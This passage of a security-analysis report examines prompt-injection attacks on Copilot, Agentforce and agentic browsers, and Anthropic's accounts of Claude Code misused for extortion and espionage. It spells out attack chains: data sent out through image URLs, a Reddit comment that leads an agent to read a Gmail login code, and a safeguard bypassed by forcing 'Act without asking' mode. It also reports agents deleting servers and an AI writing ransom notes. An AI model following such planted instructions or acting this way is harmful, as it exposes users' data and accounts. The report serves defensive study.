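The classifier had to judge wording, and Ravia notes that the email could pass for instructions to its human reader. The failure of the two middle defences is more surprising, because they were rules in code and didn't depend on the model's judgement. But such rules only work for the cases they cover, and one of Microsoft's own services was on the approved list and could pass a request on to a server that was not. The references were meant to expose the model's mistakes, but the model controlled them, and Copilot obeyed an instruction not to mention the email.

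Accounts differ on how much an attacker could have taken. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the data at risk potentially included everything Copilot had access to. Ravia makes the narrower claim that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, such as the chat history and the files retrieved to answer the user's question. A salary spreadsheet that Copilot could have opened but didn't retrieve would then have stayed safe unless a later question made Copilot fetch it.

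### Reading the severity score

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD. Both gave the attack 3.9 points for ease. NVD added 3.6 points for the damage, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft added 4.7 because it thought an attacker could also alter some data, then multiplied the sum by 1.08 to get 9.3 because it judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable program.

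Both analysts also answered "none" for user interaction. That fits the label "zero-click", but the employee still has to ask Copilot something. Microsoft answered "required" for the GitHub Copilot flaw, where a developer had to ask the agent for help, and the same answer here would lower its score to 8.2. Perhaps Microsoft reasoned that asking questions is normal use of an office assistant. Ordinary use was enough for the attack to work, which is the useful fact for a company deciding how much to worry.

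The entry lists no affected version because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers don't install it. Once Microsoft had finished the repair, nobody could use the flaw, so the EPSS forecast of about 7 percent that GCVE still displays has little meaning.

The drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the attack either, because they can't install an old version of Copilot as they could with Cursor. The main public evidence that EchoLeak worked is therefore Aim Labs' description and Microsoft's confirmation. That is enough for step 2 of the evidence scale, because Microsoft had no reason to admit to a critical flaw that didn't exist.

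### The discoverers and the later case study

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, after spending about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the fix that month. Aim Labs withheld its findings until 11 June, when Microsoft also published its advisory. Gruss told Goldman that the delay was "on the (very) high side", and thought Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw.

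Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, published their academic case study in September. They credit Aim Labs with the discovery and cite its report for almost every technical detail. A reader who finds the case study first could easily mistake them for the discoverers, because it has "EchoLeak" in its title and explains the attack step by step. Their paper adds a discussion of defences but does not independently confirm that the attack worked.

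Their title also calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. In the paper this means that the attack worked on a product in commercial use, since they state that Microsoft fixed the flaw before it did any harm. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on deception in AI agents, goes further and describes EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". It cites sources for this description but names no victim, and both Microsoft and the discoverers contradict it. Recording EchoLeak as a mass theft based on that description would move it from step 2 to step 4 without any new evidence.

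### What "no customers affected" can rest on

Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's advisory also denied any exploitation in the wild. Aim Security was more careful. Ravia wrote that his team was "not aware" of any affected customers, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence anyone had been targeted.

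"We know of no victim" can be true even if nobody has looked, whereas establishing that there was no victim requires a search that would have found one. The two claims are easily confused. Reddy and Gujral write in their timeline that later analyses "confirm" the absence of exploitation, but they cite Aim Labs, which could report only that it knew of none. Ravia cites Microsoft for the stronger claim that there was no victim. All these statements therefore amount to one company's assurance.

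Microsoft was in a good position to search for signs that anyone had used the flaw, because it ran the mailboxes that would have received the emails and the service that wrote the answers. In the zero-click version, the stolen data also left through a Microsoft service. Reddy and Gujral note that the attacker's server might receive a request from Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft may have had records of such requests. Searching those records for unfamiliar destinations could have revealed thefts that no customer had noticed.

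But the spokesperson didn't mention a search. A stronger statement would explain which records Microsoft checked, how far back they went and what would have counted as a sign of the attack. Meta gave some of this information when it explained how it had counted the accounts in the Instagram takeovers.

A little probability shows why the quality of the search matters so much. Let $p$ be the probability, before any search, that somebody used the flaw, and let $s$ be the chance that the search would find such use. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

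$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

Suppose an investigator starts with a 5 percent estimate that an outsider has used the flaw. A search that finds nothing lowers the estimate to about 0.5 percent if it would have caught nine attacks out of ten, but only to about 4.5 percent if it would have caught one in ten. If the company didn't search, the estimate stays at 5 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often outsiders use such flaws before researchers report them.

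The employee would have seen at most a broken image in an otherwise normal answer, with no reference to the email behind it. A lack of customer complaints is therefore very weak evidence that no attack took place.

The effort involved is better evidence, because specialists took three months to find a way past all the defences, which makes it less likely that a casual criminal got there first. A well-funded spy agency could have done it, though, and would have kept quiet. Aim Labs also can't have been sure it was alone, since at least two other researchers found the GitHub Copilot flaw around the same time as Rehberger.

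This evidence makes it likely that nobody used EchoLeak against real companies on a large scale, because Microsoft would probably have noticed thousands of requests to strange servers once it knew what to look for. A handful of thefts from carefully chosen targets is much harder to rule out. An organisation that still has its mail from early 2025 could search it for hostile emails, and finding even one from before the repair would move the case to step 3.

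### Three things a data thief needs

Willison, in a short post of June 2025 with the same title as Ravia's article, places EchoLeak in a family of attacks that researchers had already seen in a dozen products. He calls the cause the "lethal trifecta", a combination of three properties:

- The system has access to private data.
- It reads text that an attacker can influence.
- It has a way to send information out.

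To steal data through an assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to have access to private data, a way to receive the attacker's text and a way to send data out. Checking for all three is therefore a useful way to judge a product before anyone has attacked it. The customer-service agent that Zenity built in Copilot Studio had all three: customer records, an inbox open to strangers and permission to send email. AI web browsers such as Comet have them almost by design.

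Aim Labs calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", which Ravia defines as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. This is another example of the confused deputy, in which an outsider uses the employee's access through Copilot. The definition is difficult to turn into a rule because assistants have legitimate uses that combine trusted and untrusted text. For example, an employee might ask Copilot to check a customer's complaint against the internal price list, which requires reading both.

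Willison's condition avoids that difficulty because it refers only to what the system is connected to, which an engineer can check without interpreting any text. A filter or a well-trained model may still stop an attack on a system that meets the condition. A system that doesn't meet it is protected only against data theft. Zenity's attack with false bank details needed no outward channel, because the intended harm was a payment by the employee.

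Three later flaws show how well the condition fits products with different defences.

### ForcedLeak: a web form as the way in

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to build their own AI agents. Many also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead function, which puts a form on a website where potential customers can leave their details. *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, a SecurityWeek article, gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill in these forms. The details go into the company's customer database as a "lead", and a stranger can write almost anything in the description field.

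The security company Noma planted instructions in a lead submitted through the web form. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent read the instructions and put other leads' email addresses into an image's URL (Willison, 2025, *ForcedLeak*). All three parts of the condition were present: the customer database, the web form and the image.

Salesforce restricted where data could go, but its rules still trusted a domain (a website name) whose registration had expired. An attacker could have registered the domain and received the data there. Getting past this control didn't require tricking the model, because Salesforce had neither renewed the domain nor removed it from the trusted list.

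The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 and reports that it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. It dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025, less than seven weeks after Gruss told Goldman that Agentforce might share EchoLeak's problem. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had regained the expired domain by 8 September and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

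None of these accounts reports a victim. The Hackread headline suggests there was one, but the article describes a vulnerability and its repair. It also passes on advice that customers audit their existing leads for unusual submissions. Such an audit is more helpful than a vendor's assurance because the hostile text would still be in the customer's own records. A company that found such a lead would have evidence of an attempt, but would need a record of outgoing requests to find out whether any data had left.

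### Reprompt: one click and no question

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both needed an employee to ask the assistant something. In January 2026, the data-security company Varonis described an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for private users, in which the victim didn't have to ask anything. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot could contain a question, which Copilot answered as soon as the page opened. The feature saves users typing, but it also let an attacker write the question.

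The victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot then followed the attacker's text in the victim's logged-in session and fetched further instructions from the attacker's server. This let Varonis ask for the victim's name, then their location, then a summary of an earlier conversation, and adapt each request to the last answer. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the chat. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive details from outgoing requests, but it didn't cover every request.

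The condition holds here too, but the untrusted text arrived by an unusual route. It was part of the outside data, $d_t$, in EchoLeak and replaced the user's own message, $p_t$, in Reprompt. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside content so that the model treats it as information, not orders. That might have helped against EchoLeak, but it would not have helped against Reprompt's opening message, which reached Copilot as the user's own and so would not have been marked.

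Varonis presents Reprompt as "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak because Reprompt needs no prompt from the user. The number of clicks an attack needs is a poor measure of how easy it is. EchoLeak worked without a click, but the attacker had to wait for the user to ask a question that happened to bring up the email. With Reprompt, the attacker controlled the conversation once the user clicked a link. Which attack is easier depends on how readily the target clicks on links and how often they use Copilot.

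BeyondMachines reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw on 31 August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, 135 days later. Salesforce took 42 days to fix ForcedLeak. Varonis gives no severity score. PointGuard AI's *Copilot “Reprompt” Attack Enables Session Hijack and Data Exfiltration* states that there was no evidence of the flaw being used in real attacks, but PointGuard AI is another security vendor and its summary doesn't describe a search for victims.

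Such a search would be harder than for ForcedLeak. A victim who saved the link would have only the first instruction, because the later ones came from the attacker's server. Varonis warns that monitoring software on the victim's side would also miss those later instructions. Only Microsoft's records of the session, if it kept them, could show what Copilot had sent.

### SearchLeak: the same idea in the business product

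Varonis wrote in January that Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but in June it published an attack on those customers. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how a link could carry instructions into Copilot Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The researchers were surprised that the technique from Reprompt worked there, because they expected the business product to have stronger protection. The January statement was probably correct about Reprompt as a whole, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that the business product was safe from this kind of link.

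One click was again enough to make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. A safeguard meant to make such images harmless took effect only after the client had requested the image. The client allowed the request because it went to a Microsoft service on the approved list, and that service then contacted the attacker's server.

Varonis lists salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. The demonstration it describes in detail extracted an email's subject line. That can be serious, because some companies put login codes there. It is also reasonable to expect the same method to work on other text. But a case record should list the subject line as demonstrated and the acquisition plans as inferred.

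Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, records that the company had already fixed the flaw, that customers needed to do nothing and that nobody had exploited it. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" but scored it 6.5 out of 10. The rating and the score can differ because the rating is Microsoft's own judgement. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives NVD's score as 7.5. TechRadar reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical", perhaps because Varonis had written that it had a maximum severity rating of critical.

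The gap between SearchLeak's 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3 may overstate how much less dangerous SearchLeak was. If the click SearchLeak required had been the only difference in Microsoft's scoring, SearchLeak would have scored 8.2. The other 1.7 points come from Microsoft's judgement that, unlike in EchoLeak, the harm stayed within the vulnerable program and the attacker could alter nothing. It is hard to see why those answers should differ, since both attacks took data from Copilot's context and sent it out in the address of an image.

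OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) contains a more serious misreading. Its machine-written explanation says that the attack stole sensitive data, "directly causing harm through unauthorized data exfiltration". ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* correctly describes the attack as a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation. As with Freysa's prize, the monitor recorded a harm that nobody had suffered, this time by treating a possible attack as one that had happened.

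| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search |
| Way in for the attacker's text | Email | Web form | Link | Link |
| What the victim does | Asks a question that brings up the email | Asks about the planted lead | Clicks once | Clicks once |
| Way out for the data | Image address | Image address | Copilot's own web requests | Image address |
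| Severity score | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | 9.4 | None given by Varonis | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) |
| Fixed | May 2025 | By 8 September 2025 | 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 |
| Known use against a victim | None | None | None | None |

### Which part to remove

A company that wants to break the combination has to remove one of its parts. Taking away private data would make an office assistant almost useless. A company can partly keep out strangers' text, and Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. With those restrictions, the assistant may overlook a customer's email when somebody asks about that customer. Gruss hopes for a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data inside the agent, but he describes this as ongoing research.

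That leaves the outward channel, which an assistant that summarises documents hardly needs. Microsoft and Salesforce tried to restrict it to a list of approved addresses, but in three of the four attacks the researchers got the data out through an approved address. In ForcedLeak the approved domain name had expired, while in EchoLeak and SearchLeak an approved service forwarded the request. Varonis therefore advises companies to check such lists for any service that fetches addresses on a user's behalf.

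A stricter rule would bar the client from automatically loading images from addresses the model wrote. Employees would lose some pictures in their answers, but the rule would have blocked ForcedLeak, SearchLeak and the zero-click version of EchoLeak, however persuasive the attacker's text was. It would not have stopped Reprompt, where Copilot made the web requests itself. An assistant that can make such requests also needs a limit on which sites it may contact while it has private data in its context.

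## Checking whether a fix held: agentic web browsers

A few months after Microsoft fixed Reprompt, Varonis used a similar link against the business version of Copilot. A fix can stop one attack but not a close variant, so investigators need to test a company's claim that it has fixed a flaw. Agentic web browsers are useful cases because researchers have repeatedly attacked and retested them since 2025.

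An agentic browser contains an agent that can read web pages, click and fill in forms for the user. Examples include Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, and ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI has discontinued. Google has built its Gemini model into Chrome, and Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, an extension that adds an agent to an existing browser.

### Why the barrier between websites doesn't stop an agent

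Ordinary browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. An origin is roughly one website. If a user has a bank's page open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, the attacker's page can't read or change the bank's. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains that this normally holds even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page.

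The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages but not the user, who can copy an account number from one tab into another. An agent acts in the user's place. It can read instructions on one site and then open another, where the browser automatically sends the cookies that keep the user logged in, so the visit looks like a normal one from the user.

Confining the agent to one site would make it much less useful, since a user may want it to check a hotel booking against a calendar. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such data flows between sites. Existing agentic browsers frequently violated the same-origin policy, even when nobody was attacking them. These browsers also have all three things an attacker needs to steal data.

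### Brave's attack on Comet

In August 2025, two employees of the browser company Brave published an attack on Comet. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the demonstration, which went as follows:

1. The attacker wrote instructions in a comment on Reddit, a discussion site, and hid them behind the tag that conceals spoilers.
2. A user opened the discussion in Comet and clicked the button for a summary.
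3. The agent read the comment and followed its instructions. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
4. The agent started a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password, a code that works for a single login.
5. The agent opened the user's Gmail account, read the code, and posted both the address and the code in a reply to the attacker's comment.

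The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after asking for the summary, and the attacker only needed to be able to post a comment on Reddit. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the Reddit page from reading the user's email, but it didn't stop the agent, which opened Gmail as the user might have done.

This was a proof of concept, and Brave reported no victim, so it belongs at step 2 of the evidence scale.

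### The repair and the retests

Chaikin and Sahib give an unusually full timeline of the repair.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and made a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave tested again, found the fix incomplete and sent more details |
| 11 August | Brave told Perplexity that it would publish in a week |
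| 13 August | Brave's final test suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw |
| 20 August | Brave published |
| Later, undated | Brave found that Perplexity had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again |

Perplexity's public reply was more confident. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying "This vulnerability is fixed" and adding that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* also reported that Perplexity had fixed the issue, which was a fair summary of Brave's post before the update. Someone who read only that article wouldn't know that Brave had changed its mind, so an investigator should always check the latest version of the original disclosure.

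Perplexity and Brave may both have been right. By "this vulnerability", Perplexity could have meant the attack that Brave had reported, while Brave's update concerns the wider kind of attack. Saying that a vulnerability is fixed can mean at least three things, which need different tests.

| What "fixed" may mean | How to test it | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original message no longer works | Send it again, many times | A reworded message may work |
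| Messages of this kind no longer work | Try new wordings and new hiding places, such as images | An untried wording may work |
| The agent can no longer take the harmful action | Ask the agent openly to take it | The agent may reach the same data another way |

Repeated testing matters because a model may respond differently to the same message each time. Suppose a fix lowers an attack's success rate to 10 percent. A tester who tries the attack five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing it fail every time, and may then conclude that it no longer works. The tester would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent. Chaikin and Sahib don't say how often they ran their test on 13 August.

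Small changes in wording can also mislead a tester. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack page whose fake system warning contained three misspelled words. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who made the same corrections before a retest would have wrongly concluded that Perplexity had fixed the vulnerability.

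The record of a retest should include its date as well as the version number. According to Trail of Bits, Comet's agent sessions run on Perplexity's servers, so the company may be able to change the agent without users installing anything.

### Which of Brave's claims others confirmed

Brave competes with Perplexity, so it had something to gain if people distrusted Comet. Chaikin and Sahib found the flaw while comparing Comet with Brave's own assistant, Leo, for which the company was developing similar abilities. They end their post by promoting Brave's plans for nearly 100 million users.

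Perplexity confirmed the original flaw when it acknowledged the report and made a fix. The best support for the wider weakness comes from Trail of Bits, a security company that Perplexity had hired to test Comet before its launch. In April 2025, three months before Brave's report, Trail of Bits' testers built five attack pages. If a user asked for a summary of any of them, the agent sent emails from the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. On some pages, the testers wrote that a security check required the agent to copy the text, and on one they imitated a message from the user.

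Perplexity's security lead says in the Trail of Bits article that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But Comet launched in July, and by 25 July Brave had again used a request for a summary to get data out of Gmail, so the earlier repairs had not stopped that kind of attack. Because Trail of Bits published its account only in February 2026, readers of Perplexity's August statement could not have known that this was at least the second round of fixes.

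The security company Guardio also found, in a separate audit, that Comet left users exposed to phishing, according to Tom's Hardware. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes hidden prompts that made Comet show users phishing links, and reports that Perplexity later raised the flaw's severity rating.

These tests used different attacks from Brave's. They support the claim that text on a web page could take control of Comet's agent, but not the claim that the August fix was incomplete. Only Brave's statement supports that claim. Perplexity could have addressed it by publishing its own retest results.

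### Screenshots and other browsers

On 1 October 2025, Brave reported another vulnerability in Comet. Users could take a screenshot of a web page and ask the agent about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe writing instructions in faint blue on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. Comet extracted the words from the picture and passed them to the model, which followed them. A filter that checked only the text of the page would have missed them.

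The same post describes a flaw in Fellou, another agentic browser. Fellou resisted hidden instructions to some extent but treated visible text on a page as trustworthy. It sent a page's content to the model whenever a user asked the agent to go there, even if the user didn't request a summary. Brave reported the flaw on 20 August and published both findings on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix for either. Brave also found a prompt injection in a third browser, Opera Neon, but temporarily withheld the details at Opera's request.

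LayerX, a security company, put the instructions for its CometJacking attack in a link. The attack worked much like Reprompt. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) quotes a report that the link's instructions directed Comet's agent to consult its memory and connected services, such as email and calendar, instead of searching the web. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, a commentator's newsletter, Perplexity at first classified the report as having no security impact.

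Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports successful attacks on several agentic browsers but doesn't name them, because the vendors declined to take part in coordinated disclosure. Its advice that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents is useful, but users can't tell from the article whether their own browser was affected or has since been fixed.

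### A patch that reportedly lasted three hours

Anthropic's Chrome extension had a different weakness, which the company Koi Security named ShadowPrompt. In March 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reported that the extension trusted anything from Anthropic's site claude.ai or its subdomains. An ordinary programming error on one subdomain let outsiders run code there, so an attacker could give Claude orders as soon as a user visited the attacker's page. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41.

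AI Central reports that in May, LayerX found a similar problem and named it ClaudeBleed. Claude's browser extension still accepted commands from any script running under claude.ai, including scripts injected by other browser extensions. In the demonstration, a malicious extension that requested no permissions got Claude to share a file marked "Top Secret" from Google Drive and then delete the evidence. If this account is right, the March patch blocked one attack route but did not stop the extension from wrongly trusting the site.

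Anthropic's next patch, version 1.0.70, made the extension ask for permission before sensitive actions. LayerX reportedly bypassed the patch within three hours by forcing the extension into its "Act without asking" mode. GitHub Copilot had failed in a similar way a year earlier, when planted text turned off its approval setting.

The three-hour figure comes from LayerX, and AI Central doesn't mention an independent test. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) dates the general release of Claude in Chrome to August, so a test of the May version can't show whether the released one has the same weakness. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported another technique that malicious extensions could use to steer Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. All of these attacks except ShadowPrompt require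 the user to have a malicious extension installed, which makes them harder to carry out than Brave's attack with a Reddit comment.

### Perplexity's filter and its limit in code

Perplexity has tried both to recognise hostile text and to limit what the agent can do. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, November 2025) presents its work on detecting instructions injected into web pages. According to The Decoder, the company says its detector caught 91 percent of attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that the security company Lasso used standard techniques to get 36 percent of its attacks past the detector within hours. The two tests used different attacks, and getting past the detector doesn't always mean taking control of Comet, which may have other defences. But a detector that misses even 9 percent of attacks doesn't show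 that this kind of attack no longer works.

TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked* describes an attack, discovered by Zenity, in which an attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet about the meeting, the agent searched the computer for files with names like "passwords" and sent their contents to the attacker. Perplexity then added a limit in code that stops the agent from opening any file on the user's computer through the browser, regardless of the prompt.

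A tester can check this fix without designing an attack, by directly asking the agent to open a harmless local file. If it can't, an invitation from a stranger shouldn't be able to make it do so by the same route. But Zenity had also used an invitation to steal passwords from a password manager, and blocking access to local files wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of published safety information on AI agents, found no third-party tests of Comet. Trail of Bits published its account of the April 2025 audit in the same month as the survey. The browser had therefore been tested, but the lack of published tests left customers with no way to check the repairs.

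### OpenAI's retrained agent

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with a mode in which the agent worked without the user's logins. Fortune (2025) also mentions Watch Mode, which was meant to keep users attentive while the agent used sensitive sites. Within days of the launch, people demonstrated successful prompt injections on social media. In one, a web page's buttons copied a hidden link to the user's clipboard.

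OpenAI then automated the search for such attacks by training a language model to attack the agent, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). This model proposed an injection, received a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revised the text several times. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked it to draft an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the attacks found this way and released the new version to all Atlas users.

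This approach is better than blocking a single message because it deals with many wordings at once. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't easily give firm guarantees against prompt injection, and still advises people to use the logged-out mode where possible. Its post doesn't include the attacks' success rates before and after the training, so outsiders can't judge how much the agent improved.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas a few weeks later, in late January and early February 2026. They built a page that embedded a page from another site. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed instructions on the outer page, copied the embedded content and entered it into a form that sent it to the attacker. The attack requires certain cookie settings and a site that allows others to embed its pages, but it shows that the retrained agent would still follow at least one injection.

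OpenAI declined the report because it thought the report lacked a complete prompt injection attack, but the researchers call their demonstration a full proof of concept. Others could normally use the researchers' published test pages to settle the disagreement, but Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that OpenAI set Atlas's closure for 9 August 2026. Stan describes the closure as part of a cut in side projects, so it shouldn't be read as an admission that the browser was unsafe. Hawkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* that OpenAI applied what it had learned to its other products. Those products need their own tests because their agents may have different permissions.

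### How the other browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried seven browsers in all. The agents in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet could also read embedded pages from other sites, so the barrier between sites in these browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. The researchers didn't complete an attack on any of the three. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox could not read embedded pages. Firefox was the most restrictive and least capable because its agent got a page's text only when the user clicked a button.

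Microsoft, which makes Edge, supported the research with gifts. The results don't look biased in its favour, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that only Edge's agent freely read tabs from different sites.

Google and Anthropic each use a safeguard that doesn't depend entirely on the model recognising an attack. Google tries to limit Gemini to sites relevant to the user's task, but it is unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant and whether a malicious page could influence that decision. Anthropic prevents Claude from opening some sensitive sites, including banks. Blocking bank sites protects the user's bank account but not their email, where many other services send login codes.

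Zenity's demonstrations at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 show why email matters. The researchers planted text in places such as calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports these results, among others:

| Agent | What the researchers got it to do |
|---|---|
| Comet | Take over the user's computer, and steal the passwords from a password manager |
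| Atlas | Swap a cheap Amazon order for an Xbox, and make private GitHub projects public |
| Claude in Chrome | Send phishing emails, and log in to accounts with codes from the user's email |
| Copilot in Edge | Open a website that ran malware |
| Gemini in Chrome | Delete servers that the user rented from AWS |

A year after Brave's demonstration, an attacker could still get a different company's agent to use login codes from its user's inbox. Perplexity had fixed the flaw that let an attacker take over the computer. Google was the only one of the five companies to fix everything Zenity reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing. A company's failure to reproduce an attack deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have fixed it, since both may rest on too few attempts.

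LayerX had similar success in June with an attack called BioShocking, which presented the theft to the agent as a move in a game with its own rules. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, lists Atlas and Comet among the browsers it worked on. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that all six tools leaked data and that most vendors had not yet fixed the problem.

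### No confirmed theft

These are all demonstrations by researchers, and none of the reports identifies a user who lost data or money. OpenAI describes how it would respond to attacks in the wild but doesn't report a victim. As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft through a hijacked browser agent, so the browser cases stay at step 2.

That is only modestly reassuring, because this kind of theft would be easy to miss. The bank or email service would see its customer's usual browser, already logged in. An investigator would need the agent's record of the pages it read and the actions it took, and a copy of the hostile page as it was on the day of the theft. Brave's attack would have been easier to trace than most, since it left the stolen code in a public Reddit comment.

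## Weighing a company's own account: Claude Code in extortion and espionage

Anthropic disclosed an extortion campaign in August 2025 and an espionage campaign that November, both large attacks that people carried out with Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude Code and holds the records of what the agent read and did, and most of what the public knows about either attack comes from the company. It is better to judge each claim separately than to accept or reject Anthropic's account as a whole. A reader can ask whether the company was in a position to know and whether it gains if people believe the claim.

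### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money not to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read with every request. The file contained a cover story about testing networks under official support contracts, a list of preferred methods, and rules for ranking targets. According to one of Anthropic's illustrations, the criminal had also turned off confirmations, so the agent didn't stop to ask for approval.

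| Stage | What the operator decided | What Claude Code did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Which kinds of target came first | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses |
| Breaking in | Which methods to prefer | Worked out how to get into each network, collected passwords and disguised malware |
| Stealing data | That the aim was to make money from confidential records | Chose which data to take and sorted it |
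| Extortion | To threaten publication instead of locking the victims' files | Studied the victims' finances, suggested ransoms and wrote the notes |

Anthropic puts the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage of its report, but writes in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It doesn't mention whether anyone paid, so these sums should not be counted as losses.

The report also includes a ransom note and a summary of a break-in, but Anthropic labels both "simulated". The company may have rewritten them to protect the victims and to avoid giving other criminals a template. The two texts illustrate Anthropic's account but are not evidence for it, so a journalist who quoted the note as Claude's own words would mislead readers.

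Anthropic was nevertheless well placed to know about the thefts, because its service would have received the results of Claude Code's commands, including lists of victims' files and parts of their records. Anthropic would not have seen a ransom payment unless the criminal told Claude about it. It is also unclear from the phrase "potentially affecting" whether all 17 organisations lost data or some only came under attack.

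### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025. It counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It did not name the targets.

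The operators had built software that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude. These instances used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools, which the operators had connected through MCP. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases:

1. An operator entered a target and persuaded Claude to take part.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for possible ways in.
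3. Claude found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code. A person then approved the actual break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network and tested where they worked. A person reviewed them and decided whether to use them on especially sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. A person approved what to take.
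6. Claude documented the attack so that other operators could continue it.

In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one break-in described in the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes.

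### How the operators persuaded Claude

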